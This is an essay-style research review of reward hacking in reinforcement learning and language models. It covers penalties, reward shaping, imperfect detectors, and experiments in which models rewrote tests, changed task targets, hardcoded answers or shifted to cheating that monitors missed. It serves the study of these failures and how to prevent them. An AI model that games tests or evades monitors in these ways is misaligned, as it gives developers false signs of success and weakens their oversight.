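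A related problem in chat models is over-refusal, where a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, using only the first token of each response to keep the calculation manageable. In a coding task, penalising exploit A could similarly discourage the model from opening the test file, even when it only needs to read the file to understand the task.

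## How added rewards and penalties create new places to get stuck

Adding a reward or penalty can make an unintended behaviour stable. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

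The agent collected reward on the half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the other half. With a reward of 1 per metre of progress and a distant goal, it would earn about 60 per lap on a circle with a radius of 30 metres.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

The bicycle reward is an example of reward shaping, which means adding reward terms to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. Designers choose a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. For each move from a state s to a state s′, they add the reward

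F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the agent rides around a loop of n steps that starts and ends at s₀. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the terms for s₁ cancel. The same happens at every later state in the loop, which leaves

γⁿΦ(s₀) − Φ(s₀)

Without discounting (γ = 1), this sum is zero, because the bicycle loses on one half of the lap what it gained on the other. With discounting, the sum for one lap may not be zero, but circling still has no advantage. If the agent rides forever, the first term shrinks to zero and the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever route it takes. The total is the same for a ride that ends in a state with zero potential. This kind of shaping therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved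 that no other kind of added reward guarantees this for every task.

A penalty on a listed behaviour is usually not potential-based. Suppose designers subtract 0.5 when a model rewrites the test file. To make this penalty potential-based, they would give the state with the altered file a potential of −0.5, and the model would get the 0.5 back when it restored the file or finished the task. Exploit A would then earn as much as before. A penalty discourages the exploit only if the model never gets the deduction back, so it has to change the total reward for some policies and not others.

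*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement, with direct shaping, which rewards the agent for its current state. A penalty at every step while the test file remains altered would be direct shaping.

Without discounting, potential-based shaping would have no effect on GRPO when each rollout gets a single total score. All the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so their shaping rewards add up to the same number, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's average.

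The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers learners that store Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that follows each action. It shows that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential. Because shaping acts as a change in the starting point, a misleading potential can slow training or push it in the wrong direction, even though the best policy stays the same. Wiewiora's result doesn't cover policy gradients, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will reach the best policy either.

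### A distance reward that traps the agent

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied a reward that keeps the goal as the best outcome but still traps the agent. The agent earns 1 if it ends an attempt at the goal, and otherwise earns minus its final distance from the goal. In their first example, the agent moves along a bent circular track and has to move away from the goal before it can get there. The distance reward draws the agent to a point where a small move in either direction would take it further from the goal, so it stays there.

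They then added what they call an anti-goal, a place the agent should avoid. If d(s, g) is the distance from the final state s to the goal g, and d(s, ḡ) the distance from s to the anti-goal ḡ, an attempt that misses the goal earns

min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)]

For example, suppose the trap is 2 metres from the goal, and another point is 3 metres from the goal and 2 metres from the trap. Under the plain distance reward, stopping at the trap earns −2 and stopping at the other point earns −3, so the trap is better. With the anti-goal at the trap, stopping there still earns −2, but stopping at the other point now earns −1. Moving away from the trap therefore increases the reward, and on the circular track the agent quickly learned to reach the goal.

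Trott and colleagues warn that a fixed anti-goal can create new traps. For instance, a dead-end corridor might start at the old trap and run at right angles to the line between the trap and the goal. The reward x metres along it is −√(4 + x²) + x, which rises from −2 at the entrance to about −0.8 after 2 metres and −0.4 after 5. The agent would learn to go to the far end, even though that is further from the goal.

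A penalty on exploit A is also fixed in advance, and it can make some useless behaviour score higher than exploit A. Unlike an anti-goal, though, a detector that flags only complete uses of an exploit gives no partial credit for moving away from it.

### Letting the policy locate the trap

Trott and colleagues propose a method called Sibling Rivalry, which moves the anti-goal as the policy changes. The agent makes two independent attempts from the same starting point with the same goal, and each attempt uses the other's final position as its anti-goal. If both attempts end in the trap, they get no credit for distance from each other, but if one ends elsewhere, it earns credit for that distance.

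The attempt that ends closer to the goal shows where the distance reward is pulling the policy. The method leaves this attempt out of the update unless it reached the goal or ended within a set distance of the other attempt. As the policy learns to reach the goal, the extra terms disappear, leaving only the original reward for success.

The researchers tested the method in a maze whose walls the agent could not see. With PPO and the plain distance reward, the agent always ended up in a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal. With Sibling Rivalry added, it reached the goal in all five runs. The researchers also tried methods that use only the reward for success. Hindsight experience replay, which treats the places a failed attempt reached as its goals, succeeded in one run of five. A method that rewards the agent for reaching states it finds hard to predict rarely found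 the goal.

The results were similar for a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. The robot failed with the distance reward alone and succeeded in every run with Sibling Rivalry. With the reward for unpredictable states, it found the goal in two of five runs. With hindsight experience replay, it eventually found the goal in three of five runs but did not learn to reach it reliably.

The method depends on how close the two attempts must be for the better one to count. If the maximum distance is too small, the agent explores too much and progresses slowly, and if it is too large, the agent falls back into the original trap. In the longest U-shaped corridors, only a carefully chosen value worked well.

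GRPO also compares several rollouts from the same starting point, but it reinforces the better ones, which draws a policy into this sort of trap. To adapt Sibling Rivalry to coding tasks, designers would need a way to measure how much two programs differ in strategy. They would also have to make sure the method didn't push a compliant model away from honest work and towards exploit B.

### Bonuses that fade

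Another remedy is to make the added reward fade as the agent gains experience. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) note that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and usually design rewards by hand, which can bias the agent towards the wrong behaviour. They compared permanently adding a designer's estimate of how good each state is to the reward with using that estimate to scale an exploration bonus. The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state, so it falls to a tenth of its first value after 100 tries.

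In a simulated maze with a misleading estimate, the agent with the fixed bonus got stuck away from the goal, while the agent with the fading bonus reached it. A fixed bonus keeps rewarding the agent for staying in the wrong place, much as the bicycle agent kept earning reward for circling.

The simulation used only three random seeds, and the agent stored a separate value for each action in each state. It planned with a learned model of the maze and got a bonus for actions it had seldom tried, so it could still compare routes once the misleading bonus faded. A policy gradient agent might have almost stopped trying other routes by then, in which case it would keep taking the same route even without the misleading bonus.

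Letting a penalty on exploit A fade would reduce the incentive to switch to exploit B, because A would start to earn reward again. But A could then return, as cheating did when Beigi and colleagues restored their flawed tests. A fading penalty therefore makes sense only if the policy has almost stopped trying A by the time the penalty disappears, or if honest work has become more rewarding than A.

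### When doing nothing becomes the safest choice

A large penalty can also teach a policy to stop attempting the task. Suppose a coding model earns 0 for leaving a task blank and 1 for solving it. At first, 20% of its attempts succeed, and the detector flags 10% of all attempts, either by mistake or because the model happened to use exploit A. After enough practice, 90% would succeed and the detector would flag only 1%. With a penalty of c for each flagged attempt, an attempt earns an average of 0.2 − 0.1c before practice and 0.9 − 0.01c after it.

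With a penalty of 5, an unskilled attempt earns −0.3 and a skilled one 0.85. Working skilfully is clearly the best policy, but the model starts out unskilled. Let x be the share of tasks it attempts and k its skill, from 0 at the start to 1 after full training. Its average reward is

J = x · (−0.3 + 1.15k)

The gradient for x is −0.3 + 1.15k, so training reduces attempts until k passes about 0.26. The gradient for k is 1.15x, so the model gains skill more slowly as it attempts fewer tasks. If attempts stop before k reaches 0.26, the model is at a local optimum, because attempting a few more tasks would lower its reward and extra skill would have no effect without attempts.

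If training adjusts x and k directly with the same step size, x² − (0.26 − k)² stays constant until x reaches 0 or 1. A model that starts with no skill therefore stops attempting tasks if it initially attempts fewer than 26% of them, and otherwise learns to do them well. The next table shows how this threshold rises with the penalty.

| Penalty | Average for an unskilled attempt | Average for a skilled attempt | Share of tasks the model must attempt at first |
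|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.89 | Any share above zero |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 26% |
| 10 | −0.8 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 20 | −1.8 | 0.70 | 72% |

Skilled work remains the best policy in every row, even where the larger penalties trap the model. A softmax policy always has some chance of attempting a task, but if its skill improves slowly, its attempts can become too rare for it to learn much within a run.

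A designer might use a penalty of 20 because the detector catches only one in twenty uses of exploit A, which makes that penalty just large enough to lower A's average reward from 1 to 0. If the detector always caught A, a penalty of 1 would do the same and leave even an unskilled attempt worth making. A better detector therefore reduces the risk of inaction, as long as it doesn't flag more honest work. Designers could also start with a small penalty and raise it as the model improves, but exploit A would yield more reward in the meantime.

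Two of the experiments by Trott and colleagues ended in inaction. In one, an agent moved around a 13×13 grid and could switch pixels on or off to reproduce a target picture. Its reward fell with each pixel that differed from the target. If a target has 20 pixels on, switching on a random pixel of the blank grid is right only about 12% of the time. Early in training, when the agent acted almost at random, switching a pixel on usually lowered its reward, so it soon stopped switching pixels. Agents trained with PPO and this reward never made progress.

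In the other experiment, an agent had to build a structure in the video game Minecraft and lost reward for each block that differed from the plan. Within about 1,000 attempts, it learned never to place a block. Sibling Rivalry prevented this in both tasks. DQN, a method that learns Q-values and takes some actions at random, also gradually learned the pixel task, but only when it received the distance reward at every step rather than only at the end.

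These agents lost reward for mistakes in the task itself rather than for a forbidden behaviour, but the effect was the same as in the coding example. A language model under a strong penalty may also learn to give short or empty answers instead of attempting the task.

### Safe strategies in games with two players

A penalty can also favour a safe strategy that earns some reward. In *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents on Monster-Hunt, a game with a monster and two apples. An agent that eats an apple earns 2. If both agents meet the monster at the same time, each earns 5, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2.

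Suppose an agent must choose between the monster and an apple, and its partner goes to the monster with probability q. Going to the monster earns 5q − 2(1 − q) on average, which beats the apple only if q is above 57%. Without the penalty for going alone, the threshold would be 40%. When both agents are still learning and seldom coordinate, the penalty makes each of them more likely to settle for apples. In 20 training runs, ordinary policy gradients only ever learned to eat apples.

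In another game, Escalation, the penalty grows during play. Two agents earn 1 each whenever they step on a moving light together. If only one steps on it, that agent loses 0.9 times the number of earlier steps they took together, and the game ends. After one shared step, continuing is worthwhile if the partner is at least 47% likely to continue. After ten, the partner must be at least 90% likely to continue. Ordinary policy gradients never learned to cooperate in this game.

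### Penalising old strategies to find new ones

Zhou and colleagues deliberately produce substitution. Their method, reward-switching policy optimisation (RSPO), trains one policy in the usual way and then trains others, each of which has to behave differently from all the earlier ones. It measures the difference by the probability that an earlier policy would have taken the same actions. If this probability is low enough, the rollout earns the ordinary task reward. Otherwise, it earns only a bonus for taking actions that the earlier policy would rarely take.

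In one test, an agent starts in the middle of an area with four landmarks and earns a reward for reaching any of them. RSPO found a policy for each landmark within four rounds of training, even without the bonus. Withholding reward for strategies it had already found was enough because a new policy could reach the other landmarks through ordinary exploration.

In the hardest version, the landmarks with higher rewards were smaller and so harder to find. The smallest landmark was an eighth of the size of the largest but earned only 30% more. RSPO was the only method tested that learned to reach it. A variant that kept the task reward for familiar rollouts and added a bonus for being different reached only the second-largest landmark. Zhou and colleagues explain that such a bonus applies to every action and can change the rewards so much that training settles on a policy that would not be a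 local optimum of the task itself.

Withholding reward was not enough in Monster-Hunt. After the first policy learned to eat apples, a new policy trained without any bonus produced rollouts too similar to the first one's throughout training. With only the bonus for different actions, RSPO still missed the best strategy, in which both agents chase the monster together. The game has a great many strategies in which the agents wait together in a corner or at an edge for the monster to come, and training could move from one to another without producing agents that chase it. RSPO found the best strategy after Zhou and colleagues added a second bonus, for rewards that the earlier policies' experience did not predict. With both bonuses, the second policy in Escalation learned to cooperate for the whole game.

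These results suggest that a penalty leads to a new strategy only if training can reach one from where it starts. RSPO has an advantage over ordinary penalised training because it usually starts each new policy from random behaviour. A coding model penalised for exploit A starts from the policy that learned A, and may have almost stopped trying anything else. It also gets no bonus for behaving differently. If it rarely tries exploit B, it is in a similar position to the Monster-Hunt policy trained without a bonus, except that it can still earn reward from honest work.

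RSPO can also find a strategy that differs from the old one only just enough to count as new. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a solution on the boundary of the constraint, which they consider undesirable and say a well-chosen threshold often avoids. Such a strategy is the closest match in these experiments to a nearest unblocked strategy, because the policy stays as close to the forbidden behaviour as the rule allows. A higher threshold rules out more of these near copies, but someone penalising exploit A can raise it only if they can measure how similar two exploits are.

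## What happened when exploits were penalised in language models

Most experiments that penalise exploits in language models use a penalty meant to cover every exploit in the task. They can show whether a model stops cheating, keeps cheating or stops doing useful work. Few deliberately leave an exploit unpenalised, so they seldom show whether the model would switch to one.

### How cheating entered Countdown-Code

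Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models on Countdown-Code with reinforcement learning alone and no penalty for cheating. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic and complied throughout the run, although rewriting the test (exploit A) or changing the problem (exploit B) would have earned them the full reward.

The researchers then trained these six models to imitate example answers before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 answers, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Developers often filter training data this way, but the filter also keeps answers that pass by cheating. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes tampered with the test, and these answers made up 1.2% of the examples, or just under 200.

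After this imitation stage, the models still cheated in almost no rollouts. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate to a peak of 80% to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The rate stayed below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and near zero in Llama-3.1-8B. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training explain why the rate stayed low in some models, but they did not test this.

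To test how much the share of cheating examples matters, they trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. The models started cheating latest when trained on the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time with any of the three sets, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% with the 5% set and at 45% to 52% with the others. The 5% set had only 100 cheating examples. The original data had more, yet Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on it, so the proportion of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number.

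The examples may also explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct relied on exploit A, since o4-mini had sometimes overridden the test too. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the smaller model that relied on exploit B, had seen no examples. In one rollout, it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failed attempts, it changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also failed to solve this problem, but it rewrote the test to accept any answer.

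### What the penalties changed, and what they left

Khalifa and colleagues tested their penalties of 0.25 to 0.75 on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after it had imitated the contaminated examples. The model mostly complied. Cheating was below 20% and honest solving was rising, but some cheating persisted, especially under the smaller penalties.

Because the penalties covered both exploits, these runs could not show whether the policy would switch from one to the other within the task. The runs also started from a model that rarely cheated, so they show that a penalty can stop an exploit from becoming dominant, which is easier than removing one that already earns most of the policy's reward.

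Two studies of Anthropic's Claude models found that exploits can spread beyond the tasks where models learned them. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) reported that models moved from simple exploits to more complex ones. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), models that had learned to exploit coding tasks went on to sabotage safety-related code and cooperate with malicious users in unrelated settings.

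Khalifa and colleagues found a milder spread of cheating to new tasks. They gave their trained models problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. A language model then looked for signs of cheating in the programs that passed those tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of passing programs that cheated was 3% before any training and 38% after training on Countdown-Code without a penalty. With penalties, it fell as low as 15%. On harder problems from the programming site LeetCode, the share fell from 14% without a penalty to 3% with penalties.

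Cheating on HumanEval usually meant writing the expected answers into the program, which the Countdown-Code penalty didn't cover. That penalty applied to altering the numbers, the target or the test. Penalising one form of cheating thus went with less of another, the reverse of substitution. But the model received no reward on HumanEval, so it had no incentive to switch exploits. The penalised model's 15% cheating rate was also still five times the rate before training, so it kept some of what it had learned.

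Removing the cheating answers from the examples before the imitation stage worked better than any penalty. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model ended up solving about 78% of problems, more than in any other condition. This requires checking each example reliably, but only once. Prompts that prohibited tampering worked less well. The stricter one led to the collapse described earlier, and with a milder one the model ended up solving about 40% of problems.

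Khalifa and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, in which the prompt mentions the loophole during training but not afterwards. The model kept the exploit, cheating in nearly all rollouts while the prompt mentioned the loophole, but it cheated in almost none once the mention was removed. Its rate of honest solving dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

### Detectors that make mistakes

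Checking files for changes is easy, but detectors for most other exploits make errors. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties based on imperfect detectors in three tasks (programming, medical advice and short biographies). They trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and ran each set-up with ten seeds, which changed the order of the training problems. The model had seen no examples of cheating, and no prompt encouraged it.

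In the programming task, the model earns 0.5 points if its program compiles and another 3 if the program is correct. It can also get all 3.5 points by replacing the function that runs the tests. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the problems. When trained without a detector, it learned to cheat in all ten runs.

Wong and colleagues count a run as cheating if exploits outnumber correct answers or if the share of correct answers falls below half its initial level. Their main measure therefore combines persistent exploiting with a collapse in correct answers.

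The researchers tried two realistic detectors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The other was a judge, a larger language model that reads each answer and rates how much it looks like cheating. Flagged answers lost 3 points, but most runs still ended in cheating. When the researchers closed the loophole and tested the trained models, those trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

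For comparison with realistic detectors, the researchers simulated detectors by taking the correct verdict on whether each answer cheated and reversing it at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as realistic detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

The detectors differ in how much reward cheating still earns, which is part of the explanation. When cheating began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems. With the 90% detector, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and 0.35 × 3 for correct answers, and loses 0.1 × 3 to false alarms, for an average of 1.25. The table repeats this calculation for the other detectors, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

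| Detector | Cheating caught | Other answers flagged | Average for cheating | Average for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Only the 90% detector made honest work clearly more rewarding than cheating. The judge was right about 86% of the time, but mostly because it rarely flagged honest answers. It missed a third of the cheating, which left cheating and honest work almost equally rewarding. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a penalty will work, because a detector with high accuracy can still miss enough cheating to keep the exploit rewarding.

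Incentives don't explain everything. Cheating has a 0.75-point advantage under the simulated 70% detector, about the same as under the probe, yet the simulated detector did at least as well. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of its errors. If every cheating answer has the same chance of getting through, training doesn't favour any particular kind. A real detector misses some kinds more than others, so training can make those kinds more common.

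During training, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A judge's accuracy beforehand did not predict how reliable it would remain during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were both right about 85% of the time on the initial test, but the model solved 19.4% of new problems after training with GLM 5.1 and 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B.

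These results are mostly examples of persistence, because the model kept using the same exploit in forms that the detector missed. Wong and colleagues note that *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had found that penalising signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning can fail to stop the cheating while making the reasoning less revealing. The move from detected to undetected versions of one exploit resembles, on a small scale, what the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts. But the programming task has only one loophole, so the experiment can't show whether a model would switch to a different exploit.

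Cheating can also stay rare while the detector weakens. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on answers from three of their unpenalised runs. It suppressed cheating almost completely, both in repeats of those runs and in runs with seven new seeds. In the repeats, the model's internal activity did not shift in a way that lowered the probe's scores, but with the new seeds the scores drifted down by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe would therefore have been less likely to detect cheating if cheating had returned in the new-seed runs.

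### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

A penalty has to take away more than the exploit gains. With a penalty of 1.5 points, cheating in the programming task would still earn 2 points even if the detector were perfect, compared with 1.55 for an honest attempt at a 35% success rate. Penalties this small did not reduce cheating in the experiments. With a penalty of 6 points and the probe's initial error rates, cheating would earn 0.44 and an honest attempt 0.97. Wong and colleagues found that cheating became less common as the penalty made up a larger share of the total reward.

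The strongest setting subtracted up to 6 points in proportion to the probe's score, so most answers lost points. In four of the ten runs, the model stopped solving problems and gave wrong answers that the probe did not flag. One of these answers made no attempt at the problem and earned 0.45 points, nearly all for compiling.

The collapse happens because GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. If none is correct and the detector penalises most of them, a useless answer that escapes the penalty scores highest, so training makes it more common. In the example run that Wong and colleagues describe, almost all the flagged answers were false alarms, so the detector was mostly punishing honest attempts, as in the earlier example where too large a penalty taught a model to leave tasks blank. Collapse was rare across all their experiments, occurring in 12 of 670 runs.

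Designers can also drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. When the probe did the flagging, this stopped its scores from drifting, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed. Even with perfect labels, cheating spread in four of ten runs, although training never rewarded an answer labelled as cheating.

Answers labelled as cheating were dropped from training. An answer got this label only if it replaced the tests, passed its own version and failed the real ones. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned the full reward, which made replacing the tests more common. Answers that tried to replace the tests but failed even their own version also stayed in. The exploit thus spread through similar behaviour that the label didn't cover. Penalising the labelled answers would have pushed against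 replacing the tests, but dropping them had no such effect.

### Runs that never took up the exploit

The clearest evidence that a model can leave an available exploit unused comes from runs without a detector. Wong and colleagues made an easier version of the programming task, in which the model solved 49% of the problems before training. The model learned to cheat in six of ten runs on this version, compared with all ten on the hard version. When it did cheat on the easier version, it started about 70 updates later on average than on the hard one.

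Cheating still scored much higher on the easier problems, where an honest attempt was worth about 2 points at first and the exploit 3.5. If the behaviour with the highest reward always won within a normal run, all ten runs should have ended in cheating. Fewer did, which fits the way GRPO gives a rare success less weight when other answers to the same problem are correct.

The researchers then extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 updates, or from about 100,000 to 200,000 rollouts. Cheating rates and performance changed only slightly. The policy could still have found the exploit in a much longer run, but the compliant runs were not about to switch to it when the experiment first stopped.

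Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, since four honest runs out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. The models started from ordinary behaviour, not from a learned exploit that was then penalised, so their compliance shows only that a model can leave an exploit unused even when it is available and would earn more reward. Easier problems also reduced cheating in runs with a detector, which suggests that a penalty works better when the model can succeed honestly.

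### Exploits that earn less than a correct answer

A model can also settle on an exploit that earns less than the intended behaviour. In Wong and colleagues' medical task, each patient's question ends with a suggested answer that is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for a reply that agrees with a doctor's answer, and 0.5 for a wrong reply that agrees with the patient. Training still made the model agree with wrong suggestions more often.

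The exploit makes sense for a model that doesn't know the answer. Always agreeing with the patient earns 1 point when the patient is right and 0.5 when the patient is wrong, or 0.75 on average. A model that ignores the suggestions has to be right more than 75% of the time to beat that. The training set consisted of questions the model found especially hard, so the exploit probably scored higher than its honest answers would have.

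Drawing on what they had learned in the programming task, Wong and colleagues then used easier questions and a detector that flagged more answers, and they dropped the answers flagged by the probe instead of penalising them. Agreement with wrong suggestions fell by about 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge. Both results matched a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of medical accuracy. This is compliance, but the exploit is a matter of degree and the original model already agreed with wrong suggestions sometimes, so the result doesn't show how a penalty affects an exploit that a model has never tried.

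In the biography task, the reward gave the number of facts twice the weight of their accuracy, and the model learned to fill its paragraphs with invented details. The share of claims that a checker could confirm fell from 23% before training to 11%. Without the double weight, it rose to 49%. A stronger judge with a lower threshold for flagging cut the rate of biographies filled with invented details by 86 percentage points. The model therefore complied, but the share of confirmed claims was 32%, still less than after training without the loophole. The improved probe cut the rate by only 9 points, so the exploit persisted.

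### Grid puzzles where training kept the exploit

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, examined whether reinforcement learning corrects exploits by itself. They turned a set of small grid puzzles from 2017 into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them, using each puzzle's visible reward. In two of the four, a hidden score differs from this reward and measures how well the agent does what the designers wanted. The researchers added no penalties of their own.

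In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. All the trained models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. The two largest earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. The exploit persisted, and according to Çağatan and Zhao, training never sampled a policy that completed laps.

The paper describes completing laps as the best policy and estimates the maximum visible reward at about 50. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model with no training on the puzzle, completed laps and earned a visible reward of only 24, with a hidden score of 48. If 24 is typical for an agent that completes laps, honest racing earns hardly more than the exploit. In that case, even if better exploration had found the laps, training might have favoured them only weakly over the exploit.

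In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile, and the agent loses points for taking it only if a supervisor is present. In two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, the visible reward reached about 25 and the hidden score about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. The models learned the short route and kept using it where the penalty didn't apply. This is also persistence, but the penalty was there from the start, so the puzzle can't test what happens when designers add one to a policy that already uses the exploit.

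In a third puzzle, Island Navigation, the agent loses a point for every step until the attempt ends, either at the goal or in the water. The smaller models collapsed into heading for the water, because failing quickly lost fewer points than wandering. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one run, but did not do so reliably in other runs.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies. Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference in the two puzzles where they tested it. In Absent Supervisor, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it, and showing the model more of its past moves did not help. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 changed nothing, and a weight of 0.1 made the models produce incoherent text. The bonus encourages variety in single words, but finding a new route takes a series of different moves.

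The experiments compared only four attempts at a time, so a rare alternative had little chance of appearing. The largest model's runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor stopped before training had settled, so longer runs might have ended differently.

### Adding penalties as exploits appear

Designers can keep adding penalties while a model trains, as the programmers do in Arbital's story. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues automated this with a method called Dynalize (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026). They tested it on replies to counselling clients and on short stories. No program can check whether such texts are good, so the reward came from a preference model, a network trained to predict which of two texts people would prefer.

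Every five updates, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers and looks for bad habits that the preference model seems to reward. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A judge checks every answer against the list, and the training reward becomes

preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty comes off the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it any more.

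Without these penalties, the preference score kept rising while quality on independent benchmarks eventually fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. On a counselling benchmark scored from 1 to 6, the model trained without penalties peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, while the model trained with Dynalize finished at 3.80. For stories, the model without penalties finished at 54.8 out of 100 and the Dynalize model at 60.5. The main judge was the same model that wrote the penalties, but two other judges confirmed the advantage in counselling.

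Dynalize added penalties for 20 habits in counselling and 15 in story writing. Rare habits disappeared within a few updates, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training. The final counselling model averaged fewer than two of the 20 habits per reply, compared with more than four for the model trained without penalties.

Penalties seemed to have little effect on habits they didn't describe. Replies that began with "Okay" became more common at the same rate as in the unpenalised run until a penalty explicitly covered them. In story writing, a penalty on excessive length was added at update 25, later removed, and had to be restored at update 45. Overlong stories had apparently become less common while the penalty applied and more common after it was removed, as an exploit might if its penalty were phased out too early.

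The counselling penalties also include what looks like a series of near substitutes. At update 25, Dynalize penalised replies that padded a simple suggestion with scientific explanation. It added more penalties for unnecessary explanations of a symptom or technique at updates 57, 102, 162 and 177, each worded differently. The model may have kept moving to versions of the habit that the existing penalties missed. But the method examined only 32 answers at a time, so it may have been slow to detect versions that already existed. Many of the listed habits also spread when there were no penalties. A second run that stopped adding penalties after the first few would help separate these explanations.

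Baldo and colleagues came closest to showing substitution when they tried to correct the preference model. They added about 15,000 new comparisons to the roughly 30,000 original ones. Each new comparison paired a high-scoring reply that had none of the listed habits with one that showed at least one of them. The retrained preference model predicted people's choices about as well as before, with 78.6% accuracy compared with 78.5%. When they trained a counselling model on its scores, benchmark quality again rose and then fell while the preference score kept climbing. Most of the habits Dynalize found this time were different from the first set.

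Removing the reward for one set of exploits therefore led to a different set in training. However, these appeared in a new run with a fresh policy, not a continuation of the run that had learned the first set, so the result doesn't show that a policy that had already learned an exploit would switch to another.

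## How early rewards and starting habits settle the outcome

In Wong and colleagues' easier programming task, six runs learned to cheat and four did not. The runs differed only in their random seed, so chance decided which ones cheated.

If a policy happens to produce a rewarded behaviour early, training makes that behaviour more likely, so the policy repeats it and receives more reward. A chance early success can become a habit this way, and how long the habit lasts depends partly on how quickly the training method concentrates probability on the behaviours already sampled.

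### A run of luck worked by hand

Suppose a policy chooses between honest work, which earns 0.6, and exploit B, which earns 1, and starts with a 50% probability of choosing each. With exact gradients, natural policy gradient would raise B's probability at every update. With samples, each update uses the reward from only one action, divided by that action's probability so that the estimates are right on average.

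If the first sample is honest work and the step size is 1, the logit for honest work rises by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which takes its probability to 77%. A second honest sample adds 0.6/0.77 = 0.78 and takes it to 88%. Further honest samples take it to 93%, 96% and 98%. The chance that the policy never samples B at all is

0.50 × 0.77 × 0.88 × 0.93 × 0.96 × 0.98 × … ≈ 0.29

So 29% of runs would never try B, although it earns more and was as likely as honest work at the start.

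Ordinary softmax policy gradient concentrates probability on one behaviour more slowly than natural policy gradient does. From the same start, successive honest samples raise the probability of honest work to 65%, 74%, 79% and 83%. After 100 in a row, the policy still has an almost 1% chance of sampling B at the next update. Under natural policy gradient, that chance would be less than one in a trillion trillion.

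### The committal rate

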